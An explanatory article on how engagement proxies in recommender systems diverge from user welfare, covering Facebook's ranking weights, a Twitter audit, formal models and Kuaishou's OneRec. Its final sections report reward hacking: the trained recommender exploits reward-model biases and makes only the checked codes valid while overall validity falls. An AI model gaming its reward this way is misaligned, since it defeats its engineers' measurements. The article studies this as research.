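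The discount for strangers could restore the original order. If only strangers interacted with the political post, its score would fall to about 0.14. But the discount does not apply when friends share such posts and argue about them, and Facebook wanted to encourage interactions between friends.

### Effects on the feed

The change worked at first by Facebook's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People spent less time on the platform overall, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but they spent more time looking at the News Feed itself, according to an internal note described by Metz.

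In April 2018 staff found that the emphasis on meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September they were using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. The ranking team concluded in early 2019 that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. They found posts from close connections more meaningful, but Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

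### How publishers and parties adapted

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. One successful post, about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

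BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook and had an interest in blaming the ranking. But a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. Controversial stories may attract both clicks and negative comments, so the correlation does not show that the comments caused the clicks.

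Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019, a Facebook team that had visited Europe reported that one Polish party's social media managers estimated the new ranking had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain told the team they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. The team heard related complaints from Taiwan and India.

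These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. No published comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effects of elections or political crises in the same period. Still, publishers and parties with different interests reported the same incentive, and the score's weights would have created that incentive.

This kind of adaptation is hard to detect before launch. An A/B test usually covers only a small share of users, so publishers have little reason to change what they produce, and the test measures how the new score ranks posts written under the old one. After launch, creators learn what does well and produce more of it. In terms of the Goodhart theorems, the ranking no longer selects from a fixed set of candidates, because creators respond to the score by adding new candidates with large discrepancies.

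Until late 2020, a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop had the same weight as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook had said from the start that it would demote posts that goaded people into commenting, but its metric still counted these replies.

### The angry reaction and other repairs

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced changes to the best-known weight, the one for emoji reactions. Facebook made each reaction worth five likes in 2017, before it introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). It lowered the weight for all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight for "angry" to zero and raised the weights for "love" and "sad" to two.

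Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Washington Post's headline, correctly noting that the five points applied to every new reaction and not just anger. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each they would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. They mattered because they were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, as Facebook's data scientists found in 2019.

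Staff had suspected a problem early on, and one warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. Proposals to lower the weight circulated from July 2019, but managers were reluctant to treat some emotions as better than others. When staff finally chose between a weight of 0 and one of 0.5, they asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable".

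After the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Merrill and Oremus give no percentages. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same update, so the angry reaction's new weight may not account for the whole improvement.

Changing this weight would not have reversed the ranking in the example above. If all the reactions to the political attack are angry and all those to the photographs are "love", the attack scores 0.40 and the photographs 0.30 under the 2020 reaction weights. The attack ranks higher because of the 30 points for a comment.

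Another fix was to give less weight to "downstream MSI" when ranking civic and health posts. This was a prediction of how much people would comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares, and Facebook ranked posts higher if it expected such a chain. In early tests, the reduction helped limit false content, and the company made the change in the spring of 2020. The reports again include no figures.

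Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of content. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In many countries at risk of violence, according to a leaked plan for Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, the company's software failed to recognise much of the civic content, so a change limited to civic content missed those posts. The team planned a one-month test with 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries and another 1% as a control group. The test would compare removing the downstream prediction for all posts with two ways of slowing reshares.

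Some weights could also be so large that corrections to a post's score had little effect. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other content until Facebook capped the factor at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores could still leave them at the top of the feed. These extreme scores show that nothing in the scoring system prevented the discrepancy from having a heavy tail, but they do not prove that it had one.

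### Meta's reply

Facebook, now called Meta, defended the change in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued that research on well-being drove the new ranking, that it had refined the ranking over time, and that political polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. It conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from relatives or old classmates with extreme views.

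This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it does not address the narrower charge that the weights rewarded divisive posts. The evidence for that charge comes from the company's own researchers.

Later experiments support part of Meta's case. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that changing participants' feeds for three months altered what they saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. These experiments changed the feeds of consenting users while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else, so the results provide little evidence about whether the 2018 weights changed what creators produced.

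### Why omitting something can be costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an optimiser pursues an objective that omits some of the things people value. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and true utility U rises with each of them. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which combinations of attributes s are possible, and improving any attribute raises C(s), which leaves less room to improve the others. The proxy objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

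One of their examples is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. With starting values chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, optimisation could proceed as follows:

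| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because revenue and engagement quality start very low. At every step after the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers utility by almost 2.

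The damage in this example has a limit, but the theorem concerns cases in which it does not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximising a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level u, however low, if two conditions hold:

- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
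- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of room used. If U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the condition holds if every sensitivity declines towards zero as its attribute grows and the room used per unit of improvement never becomes negligible. The result does not depend on which attributes the designer picks, but it does require the optimiser to keep going until the proxy approaches its maximum.

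Their main remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. The designer includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, lets the system improve them for a short time, then checks the sensitivities again. In the first row of the table, those attributes are revenue and engagement quality. In the second row, all four sensitivities are equal, so the designer should stop. In the third row, diversity and well-being have the highest sensitivity, so a designer who reached that state should switch to them.

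Each step improves true utility if the system changes the world slowly compared with the updates and does not waste resources. Without the second assumption, a system might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a system would avoid this harm if it could hold every omitted attribute constant, but they consider this difficult.

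### Does the theorem describe Facebook?

Facebook's score fits the basic setup. MSI counted interactions and relationships but not accuracy or civility, which the company handled partly through separate demotions. Feed space was limited, as Mosseri acknowledged when explaining why more posts from friends meant fewer from publishers. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since the tenth comment on a photo probably means less to its owner than the first.

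But Facebook did not maximise a fixed proxy to the end. It changed the reaction weights in 2018 and 2020, and used different mixes of content in different countries. When it removed the angry reaction from the score, harmful content fell but activity did not, so at least some of the harm was not necessary for higher engagement. The system had therefore been wasting resources in the model's terms, which violates an assumption behind the guarantee for repeated updates. No one measured total utility either. The 2018 surveys suggest that many users felt worse off, but they cannot show that the losses outweighed the benefits of the change.

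So the theorem does not prove that Facebook's score had to do harm. The history better illustrates how updating can go wrong. Staff suspected a problem with emoji reactions from the start and confirmed it in 2019, but the weight did not reach zero until September 2020. Zuckerberg also used MSI to judge a correction to MSI when he set his condition for extending the downstream fix. In the model, by contrast, the designer chooses each update by its effect on true utility. This assumption is demanding, since designers often leave out an attribute because they cannot measure it.

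### Survey-based objectives

Surveys can supply some of the missing information. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes asking people which friends they were closest to, how much particular Pages and groups mattered to them, and which links were worth their time. The company used the answers to predict what other users would value.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a more direct use of surveys in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks viewers at random while they scroll, "How well does this video match your interests?" (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). They answer on a five-point scale, and Meta trains a model on the responses. Precision in identifying users' real interests rose from 48.3% with the older signals to 63.2%,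 according to Lakhani's *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (2026).

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Meta had trained the model to predict these ratings, so this result is less surprising than the others. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so asking users what they wanted did not cause the drop in engagement that Zuckerberg had predicted in 2018. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%.

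The survey question is still narrow. A video can match someone's interests and still be false or leave them angry at their neighbours, and the question does not cover effects on other people. Social Media Today quotes Meta as listing survey sampling bias and poor service for people with little viewing history among the problems it still has to work on. The A/B test also compared groups of users, so it could not show what creators will make once they learn which videos earn high ratings.

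## Twitter's engagement ranking compared with what users say they want

Facebook's own surveys suggested a gap between what its ranking promoted and what users valued. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap on Twitter from outside the company, by asking people about individual tweets. The researchers pre-registered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick outcomes after seeing the answers.

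### The audit

In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. The team also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Comparing the two feeds helps separate the effect of the ranking from the participant's choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry commentators will see anger in both.

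Participants then rated the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author was, and how strongly the tweet made them feel the same emotions. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side, and how it affected their view of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

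The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations across participants' chronological feeds. A difference of 0.47 is about half the typical variation between one person's feed and another's.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
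| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A 2023 preprint of the same title by Milli, Carroll and colleagues reports the participants' answers behind these effects. Participants saw at least slight anger in 62% of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 52% of those in the chronological feed. They did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, but those the algorithm selected were angrier.

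Across all tweets, participants wanted slightly more of the ranking's selections (65%) than of the chronological tweets (63%), and rejected 13% of each. They also felt a little happier reading the ranking's selections, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, but participants' answers give little sign that they valued it correspondingly more. For political tweets, their answers suggest they valued the ranked selections less than the chronological ones.

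The audit tested Twitter's whole system as it stood that month, which may not have ranked tweets purely by engagement. Elon Musk, then Twitter's owner, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the engagement feeds, or roughly 8%, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter artificially boosted Musk's tweets, but he denied it.

Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets and produced similar differences, so the anger result does not depend only on participants' perceptions. Each comparison covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether such a feed changes people over time. A later field experiment on X examined that question.

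### A feed ranked by stated preference

The team used the same answers to simulate a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The team kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty each participant had rated, breaking ties at random. A variant subtracted half a point from tweets that expressed hostility to the opposing side.

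| | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader wants such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The stated-preference feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but slightly angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed. The large gain in the last row is automatic because the simulation had each person's answers. A platform would have to predict those answers, so it would satisfy users less well.

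The simulated feed, ranked by stated preference, was less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement feed. Of all the feeds, the simulated one also had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with. By contrast, Twitter's algorithm raised the right-leaning share of the political tweets shown to left-leaning participants from 8% in their chronological feeds to 16%.

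The half-point penalty cut the share of political tweets attacking the other side to 17% without making the feed less wanted. This was possible because participants wanted most tweets, so many were tied and the penalty could decide their order. But the researchers added this aim without participants asking for it. All these results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. With millions of tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

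### Why behaviour can mislead

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain the gap between what people use and what they value by supposing that each person has two sets of preferences. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

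In their model, an impulsive self reacts only to the current item, while a reflective self looks ahead and judges whether the visit is worthwhile. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
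- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, whatever the reflective self wants.

A user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing, but impulse leads the user to consume another p/(1 − p) of them. It follows that

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

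The following example uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More satisfying | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Very compulsive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them, but one cuts welfare by three quarters and the other raises it. With the last feed, a user who foresaw the outcome would not open the app. Engagement therefore climbs steadily as p rises to about 0.83, then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then quit "cold turkey".

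The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but it wrongly assumes that people want whatever they consume. Removing the profit motive would therefore not correct the mistake. In the third feed, longer sessions mean happier users, so engagement is not always misleading.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why rankers may drift towards compulsive feeds. Impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a model trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. The paper offers this as a framework for research and does not test it with new data.

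The Twitter audit fits the two-selves account, at least for politics, but it did not record which tweets kept people scrolling. It also complicates the idea that reflection leads to fairer choices. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference increased exposure to the user's own political side. Political favouritism may therefore be partly deliberate, and a feed that serves someone's considered wishes can still be bad for other people.

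### What it takes to steer a feed

If careless clicks mislead an algorithm, users could click more carefully. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, their impulsive self determines how long they stay, and the algorithm maximises total time spent. Tempting items hold everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more value from less tempting ones.

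Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 20 minutes and a rewarding one for 10. If the user always opens both, the algorithm will recommend the tempting one because it yields more watch time. For the algorithm to favor the rewarding one, the user must refuse the tempting video more than half the time, so that recommending it yields less than 10 minutes on average. The tempting video has some value too, which the user loses with each refusal.

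This sacrifice pays off only for people who look far enough ahead. When many other users like the tempting kind, so that the algorithm recommends it by default, the condition is

horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the value of the rewarding item, r_a is the value of the tempting one, and the horizon is roughly how many future recommendations the user takes into account. If the values are 10 and 8, the user must look more than 5 recommendations ahead, and if they are 10 and 9.5, more than 20. A user with a shorter horizon does better, as they value the outcomes, to accept what the algorithm offers.

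A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If k is the ratio of the two viewing times, here 0.5, and c is the small cost of pressing the button, the condition becomes

horizon > (r_b − k·r_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

With values of 10 and 8 and a cost of 1, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The algorithm can learn from the button what kind of user it has, so the user can still open the tempting video almost half the time.

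Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly models their strategies. But Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to align recommendations with their stated preferences even when they had existing controls for doing so.

### The case for engagement

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, and behaviour does reveal a lot about taste. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much Netflix increases viewing by using that information. They fitted a model to 35 days of data from about two million American users in early 2025. In the model, the chance that someone watches a title depends on how well it suits their viewing history, and is higher if Netflix recommends it.

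The researchers then simulated the same users with simpler recommenders. The chance that a user watches anything on a given day fell by 4% with a standard personalised method of the kind Netflix used around 2015, by 12% when everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% with random titles. The first two alternatives also concentrated viewing on far fewer titles.

To check the model, the team ran an experiment that made some categories more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. Most of the recommender's success came from matching titles to people. Targeted viewers watched a title more often than an average user would have without a recommendation, and making the title visible explained only 7% of that difference.

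These results quantify the Netflix engineer's comparison with random suggestions, but in terms of viewing rather than benefit. Zielnicki and colleagues, all of whom had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, decline to make precise claims about welfare. They expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, but note that the implications depend on what causes the extra viewing. In terms of the two-selves model, they cannot tell whether the recommender raises q or p. Choosing a film is probably more deliberate than scrolling to the next tweet, so viewing may be a better guide to value on Netflix than engagement is on Twitter, though the study does not test this.

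Surveys also have faults. Few users answer them, so a platform has far more clicks than survey answers to learn from. People may give answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants, and long questionnaires tire them. Milli and colleagues asked participants about some twenty tweets in half an hour, and discarded about 15% of completed surveys because participants failed attention checks.

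Self-presentation could explain some of the audit's results, if people enjoy angry politics but prefer not to admit it. But participants readily said they wanted tweets that attacked the other side, which people trying to look fair-minded would be unlikely to say. The bias may exist but be too small to account for the gap between what Twitter's ranking showed participants and what they said they wanted.

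Platforms can use both engagement and what users say they want. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. For example, Meta's survey-based ranking of Reels recently raised engagement.

### Adding editorial aims to an existing ranker

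Some aims belong to neither clicks nor individual preferences. A newspaper may want its readers as a whole to see a certain mix of news, sport and opinion. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a way to add such an aim without retraining the ranker. Their method, NAILS, multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will click an article by

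target share of the article's category / current share of that category

It then rescales the results so that each reader's probabilities add up to 1. If crime stories account for 30% of the predicted clicks and the editors want 20%, every crime story's probability falls by a third before rescaling. Someone who loves crime stories still sees more of them than other readers, because the same factor applies to everyone. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how far the new ranking replaces the old one.

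The team tested NAILS on logs from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, using two targets, the mix of articles that editors had made available and an equal share for every category. The table shows the mismatch between each reader's top ten articles and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. CaliRec is an older method that builds each list one article at a time to fit the target. The last two columns use each method's best setting.

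| Target | Original ranker | NAILS | CaliRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

By this measure NAILS made only a modest difference. It is designed to get the mix right across all readers, though, and when Kruse and colleagues pooled everyone's recommendations, it came closer to the editors' mix than CaliRec did. Under NAILS, 92% of the available articles reached at least one reader's top ten, compared with 85% under CaliRec. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved the ranker's click predictions, while equal shares generally made them worse. More correction did not always reduce the mismatch. With equal shares as the target, the mismatch was smallest at a setting of 0.3 and had risen to 4.03 at 0.99.

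The test used old logs, so it cannot show how readers would respond to the new mix. The editors' target was inferred from the articles on offer and may differ from what editors would choose if asked. Categories are a crude way to express social aims, since a political article can be fair or inflammatory. Because the formula depends on each category's current share, a newspaper would need to update the correction as readers' habits change.

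Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month live experiment with a feed that gives less prominence to people who post very heavily, shows fewer toxic posts and shows more constructive ones. Researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one, analysing about 20 million posts and surveying participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

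## Reward hacking at Kuaishou and in recommenders built on language models

The rankers in the earlier sections predict what a person will do with each post, and a separate formula uses those predictions to rank the posts. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users, has moved part of its traffic to OneRec, a single model that produces the recommendations directly. Engineers train OneRec to earn a high reward, and this training reinforces whatever outputs score well, including ones the engineers never meant to encourage.

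### How a generative recommender learns

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A generative recommender uses the same technique to produce the identifiers of items. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's system, in which each video's identifier is a code of three numbers. The system represents the video's caption, speech and images as lists of numbers and sorts all videos into 8,192 clusters, which gives the first number of the code. It then subtracts the cluster's centre and clusters what is left to get the second number, and repeats this step to get the third. Similar videos tend to share the start of their codes, so the model can apply what it learns about one video to others like it.

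The model learns partly by imitation. It is trained to predict, from a user's viewing history, the code of a video the platform showed that user. An older ranking system chose those videos, so a model that only imitates can't do much better than that system.

Kuaishou therefore adds reinforcement learning. For 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos each, and every video receives a score, the reward. Training then raises or lowers each video's probability according to its advantage:

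advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If three videos receive rewards of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The advantages depend only on how the videos compare within the group, so training makes the best video in a poor group more likely too.

### Kuaishou's reward model and the content farms

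When the model has just generated a video recommendation for someone, that person has not reacted to it yet, so Kuaishou has to estimate the reward. It uses a reward model, a separate network trained on logged clicks, long views, likes and other actions to give one score for each pair of user and video. The network can weigh the actions differently for different users, whereas X uses a fixed list of weights. But engineers still have to choose how much each action counts when they train the network.

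The reward model does carry useful information. In an A/B test on the main app, the generative model alone kept people in the app about as long as the older system did, but likes fell by 2.00%. When the reward model picked the final videos from those generated, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%.

However, it leaves out anything the logged actions do not capture. A significant share of Kuaishou's creators are viral content farms, which mostly post clipped and repurposed videos of uneven quality. The team found that OneRec showed significantly more of these videos unless a filter removed them afterwards.

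The team's fix was to change the reward. It set a limit on the share of farm videos and, once the share passed that limit, multiplied their rewards by a factor α between 0 and 1:

new reward = α · reward, for videos from content farms

Suppose the video with a reward of 0.30 in the example above comes from a farm, and α is 0.7. Its reward falls to 0.21 and its advantage drops from +1.22 to −0.46, so training now makes the model less likely to recommend it. Every farm video's reward is multiplied by the same α, so better farm videos still get higher rewards than worse ones. Scaling rewards this way cut the exposure of farm videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. As with Facebook's angry reaction, showing less of some unwanted content did not reduce engagement.

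Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this sort of update to a proxy. It has the usual weakness that someone first had to notice the farms, find a way to recognise them and decide how many were too many, and any farm that goes unrecognised keeps its full reward.

### Gaps between predicted reward and real results

People may really have watched and liked the farm videos, as their scores predicted. But a reward model can also be wrong about how people will react. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), which describes another industrial system of this type, explains that a ranking model trained on old data gives unreliable scores to recommendations unlike those it learned from. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by favouring items that the ranking model overrates, without improving the recommendations.

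Kuaishou saw hints of this in experiments that used a simpler reward, the predicted chance that a user would view the video. Engineers trained the model on videos generated by either an earlier version of it or the current version. Using the current version raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as significant. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking" caused by a poorly defined reward.

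That gap is weak evidence on its own, because time in the app depends on much besides the choice of videos. The same experiments gave stronger evidence when the model generated 512 candidates per request. Reinforcement learning then raised the predicted reward by 2.05%, while actual watch time fell by 0.41%. With 32 candidates, watch time rose, but people watched fewer videos than with the older system. The drop was 4.18% without reinforcement learning and 9.87% with it. The team then switched to the broader reward model, which raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed.

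A smaller example shows reward hacking most clearly, because the goal of generating codes that match real videos was easy to measure. Each code consists of three numbers with 8,192 possible values each, which allows about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that the model generated matched no video. The team added a reward for valid codes, but at first checked only the five most probable codes out of every 128. Those five soon became valid every time, while validity across all 128 rose for a while and then fell. When the team checked five codes at random instead, the model could no longer earn the full reward by making only the most probable codes valid, and validity across the whole set climbed to 95%.

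### Replacing the reward model with viewers' reactions

Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for moving away from the reward model. Generating and scoring extra videos took so much computation that the team could do it for only 1% of users. OneRec could also learn to exploit the reward model's biases, which would raise its scores without improving its recommendations. By then OneRec served about a quarter of the traffic, so the team had enough real user reactions to train it on those directly.

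The new reward relies mainly on watch time. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length:

q = past videos of similar length watched for no longer than this one / all past videos of similar length

Suppose someone watches 40 seconds of a 50-second video, and has watched 18 out of 20 similar videos for no longer than that. Then q is 0.9. The top quarter of viewings by q in each training batch get an advantage of +1, unless the user pressed "dislike". All disliked viewings get −1, and training excludes the rest.

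The team tested OneRec-V2 with the old reward model, with direct feedback and with both. The table shows changes on the main app relative to the first OneRec.

| | Reward model | Direct feedback | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
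| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Shares | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

All three versions share a new model design, which explains why even the one with the old type of reward beat the first OneRec. The differences between columns show the effect of the reward. On time in the app, Kuaishou's most important metric, direct feedback beat the reward model by only 0.03 percentage points, and by 0.05 on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Both differences are below the 0.1% that the earlier report treated as significant. The reward model did better on comments and shares, by far larger margins.

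According to the team, each reward increased what it measured. The reward model combined many kinds of action, so it favoured likes and comments, while the feedback reward came mostly from watch time and favoured time in the app. To keep the system simple, Kuaishou used only direct feedback in the version it then tested more widely.

### Does direct feedback remove reward hacking?

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. This is true of one kind of hacking, in which a model finds videos that a scoring network overrates, because a person has to watch the video for the model to earn the new reward.

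But the reward is still watch time, used as a proxy for satisfaction. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a compulsive feed and a satisfying feed can produce equally long sessions. A video that someone watches to the end in irritation gets +1 unless they press "dislike", and a user who regrets an hour of viewing cannot withdraw the reward. Because the reward depends on a comparison with past viewing, the standard for a good video also changes if a user's habits get worse. Direct feedback therefore removes the reward model's errors but not the discrepancy between what users watch and what they value. Direct feedback may also be easier to fake, since false accounts can supply watch time directly.

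The A/B tests measure engagement, so they cannot show how much this matters. The full OneRec-V2 raised a seven-day retention measure by 0.069% on the main app, where Kuaishou treats 0.01% as significant. That is evidence against the system having driven people away, but retention, like engagement, is a measure of behaviour.

In a further test, OneRec-V2 handled every request for 1% of users. On the main app, comments rose by 29% and time in the app by 0.4%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7%, a drop that the main metrics did not show. On Kuaishou Lite, these views fell by 36.7%. Cluster density, which seems to track how closely recommendations bunch together, rose by 11.7% on the main app and 7.9% on Kuaishou Lite. The feedback reward may have contributed, since a video that nobody has watched cannot receive it. But the test compared two whole systems, so it can't separate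 the effect of the reward from that of the new model design.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a Kuaishou paper, limits how much any one reward can influence the candidate pool. Its model has separate branches for watch time, shares and new videos, and each branch fills a fixed quota of the pool. Training one branch does not alter the others, and a penalty keeps the watch-time branch close to the general model. A flaw in the watch-time reward can therefore no longer distort the whole pool, though someone still has to choose the quotas. In an A/B test, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09% and time in the app by 0.37%.

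### Rewards borrowed from another recommender

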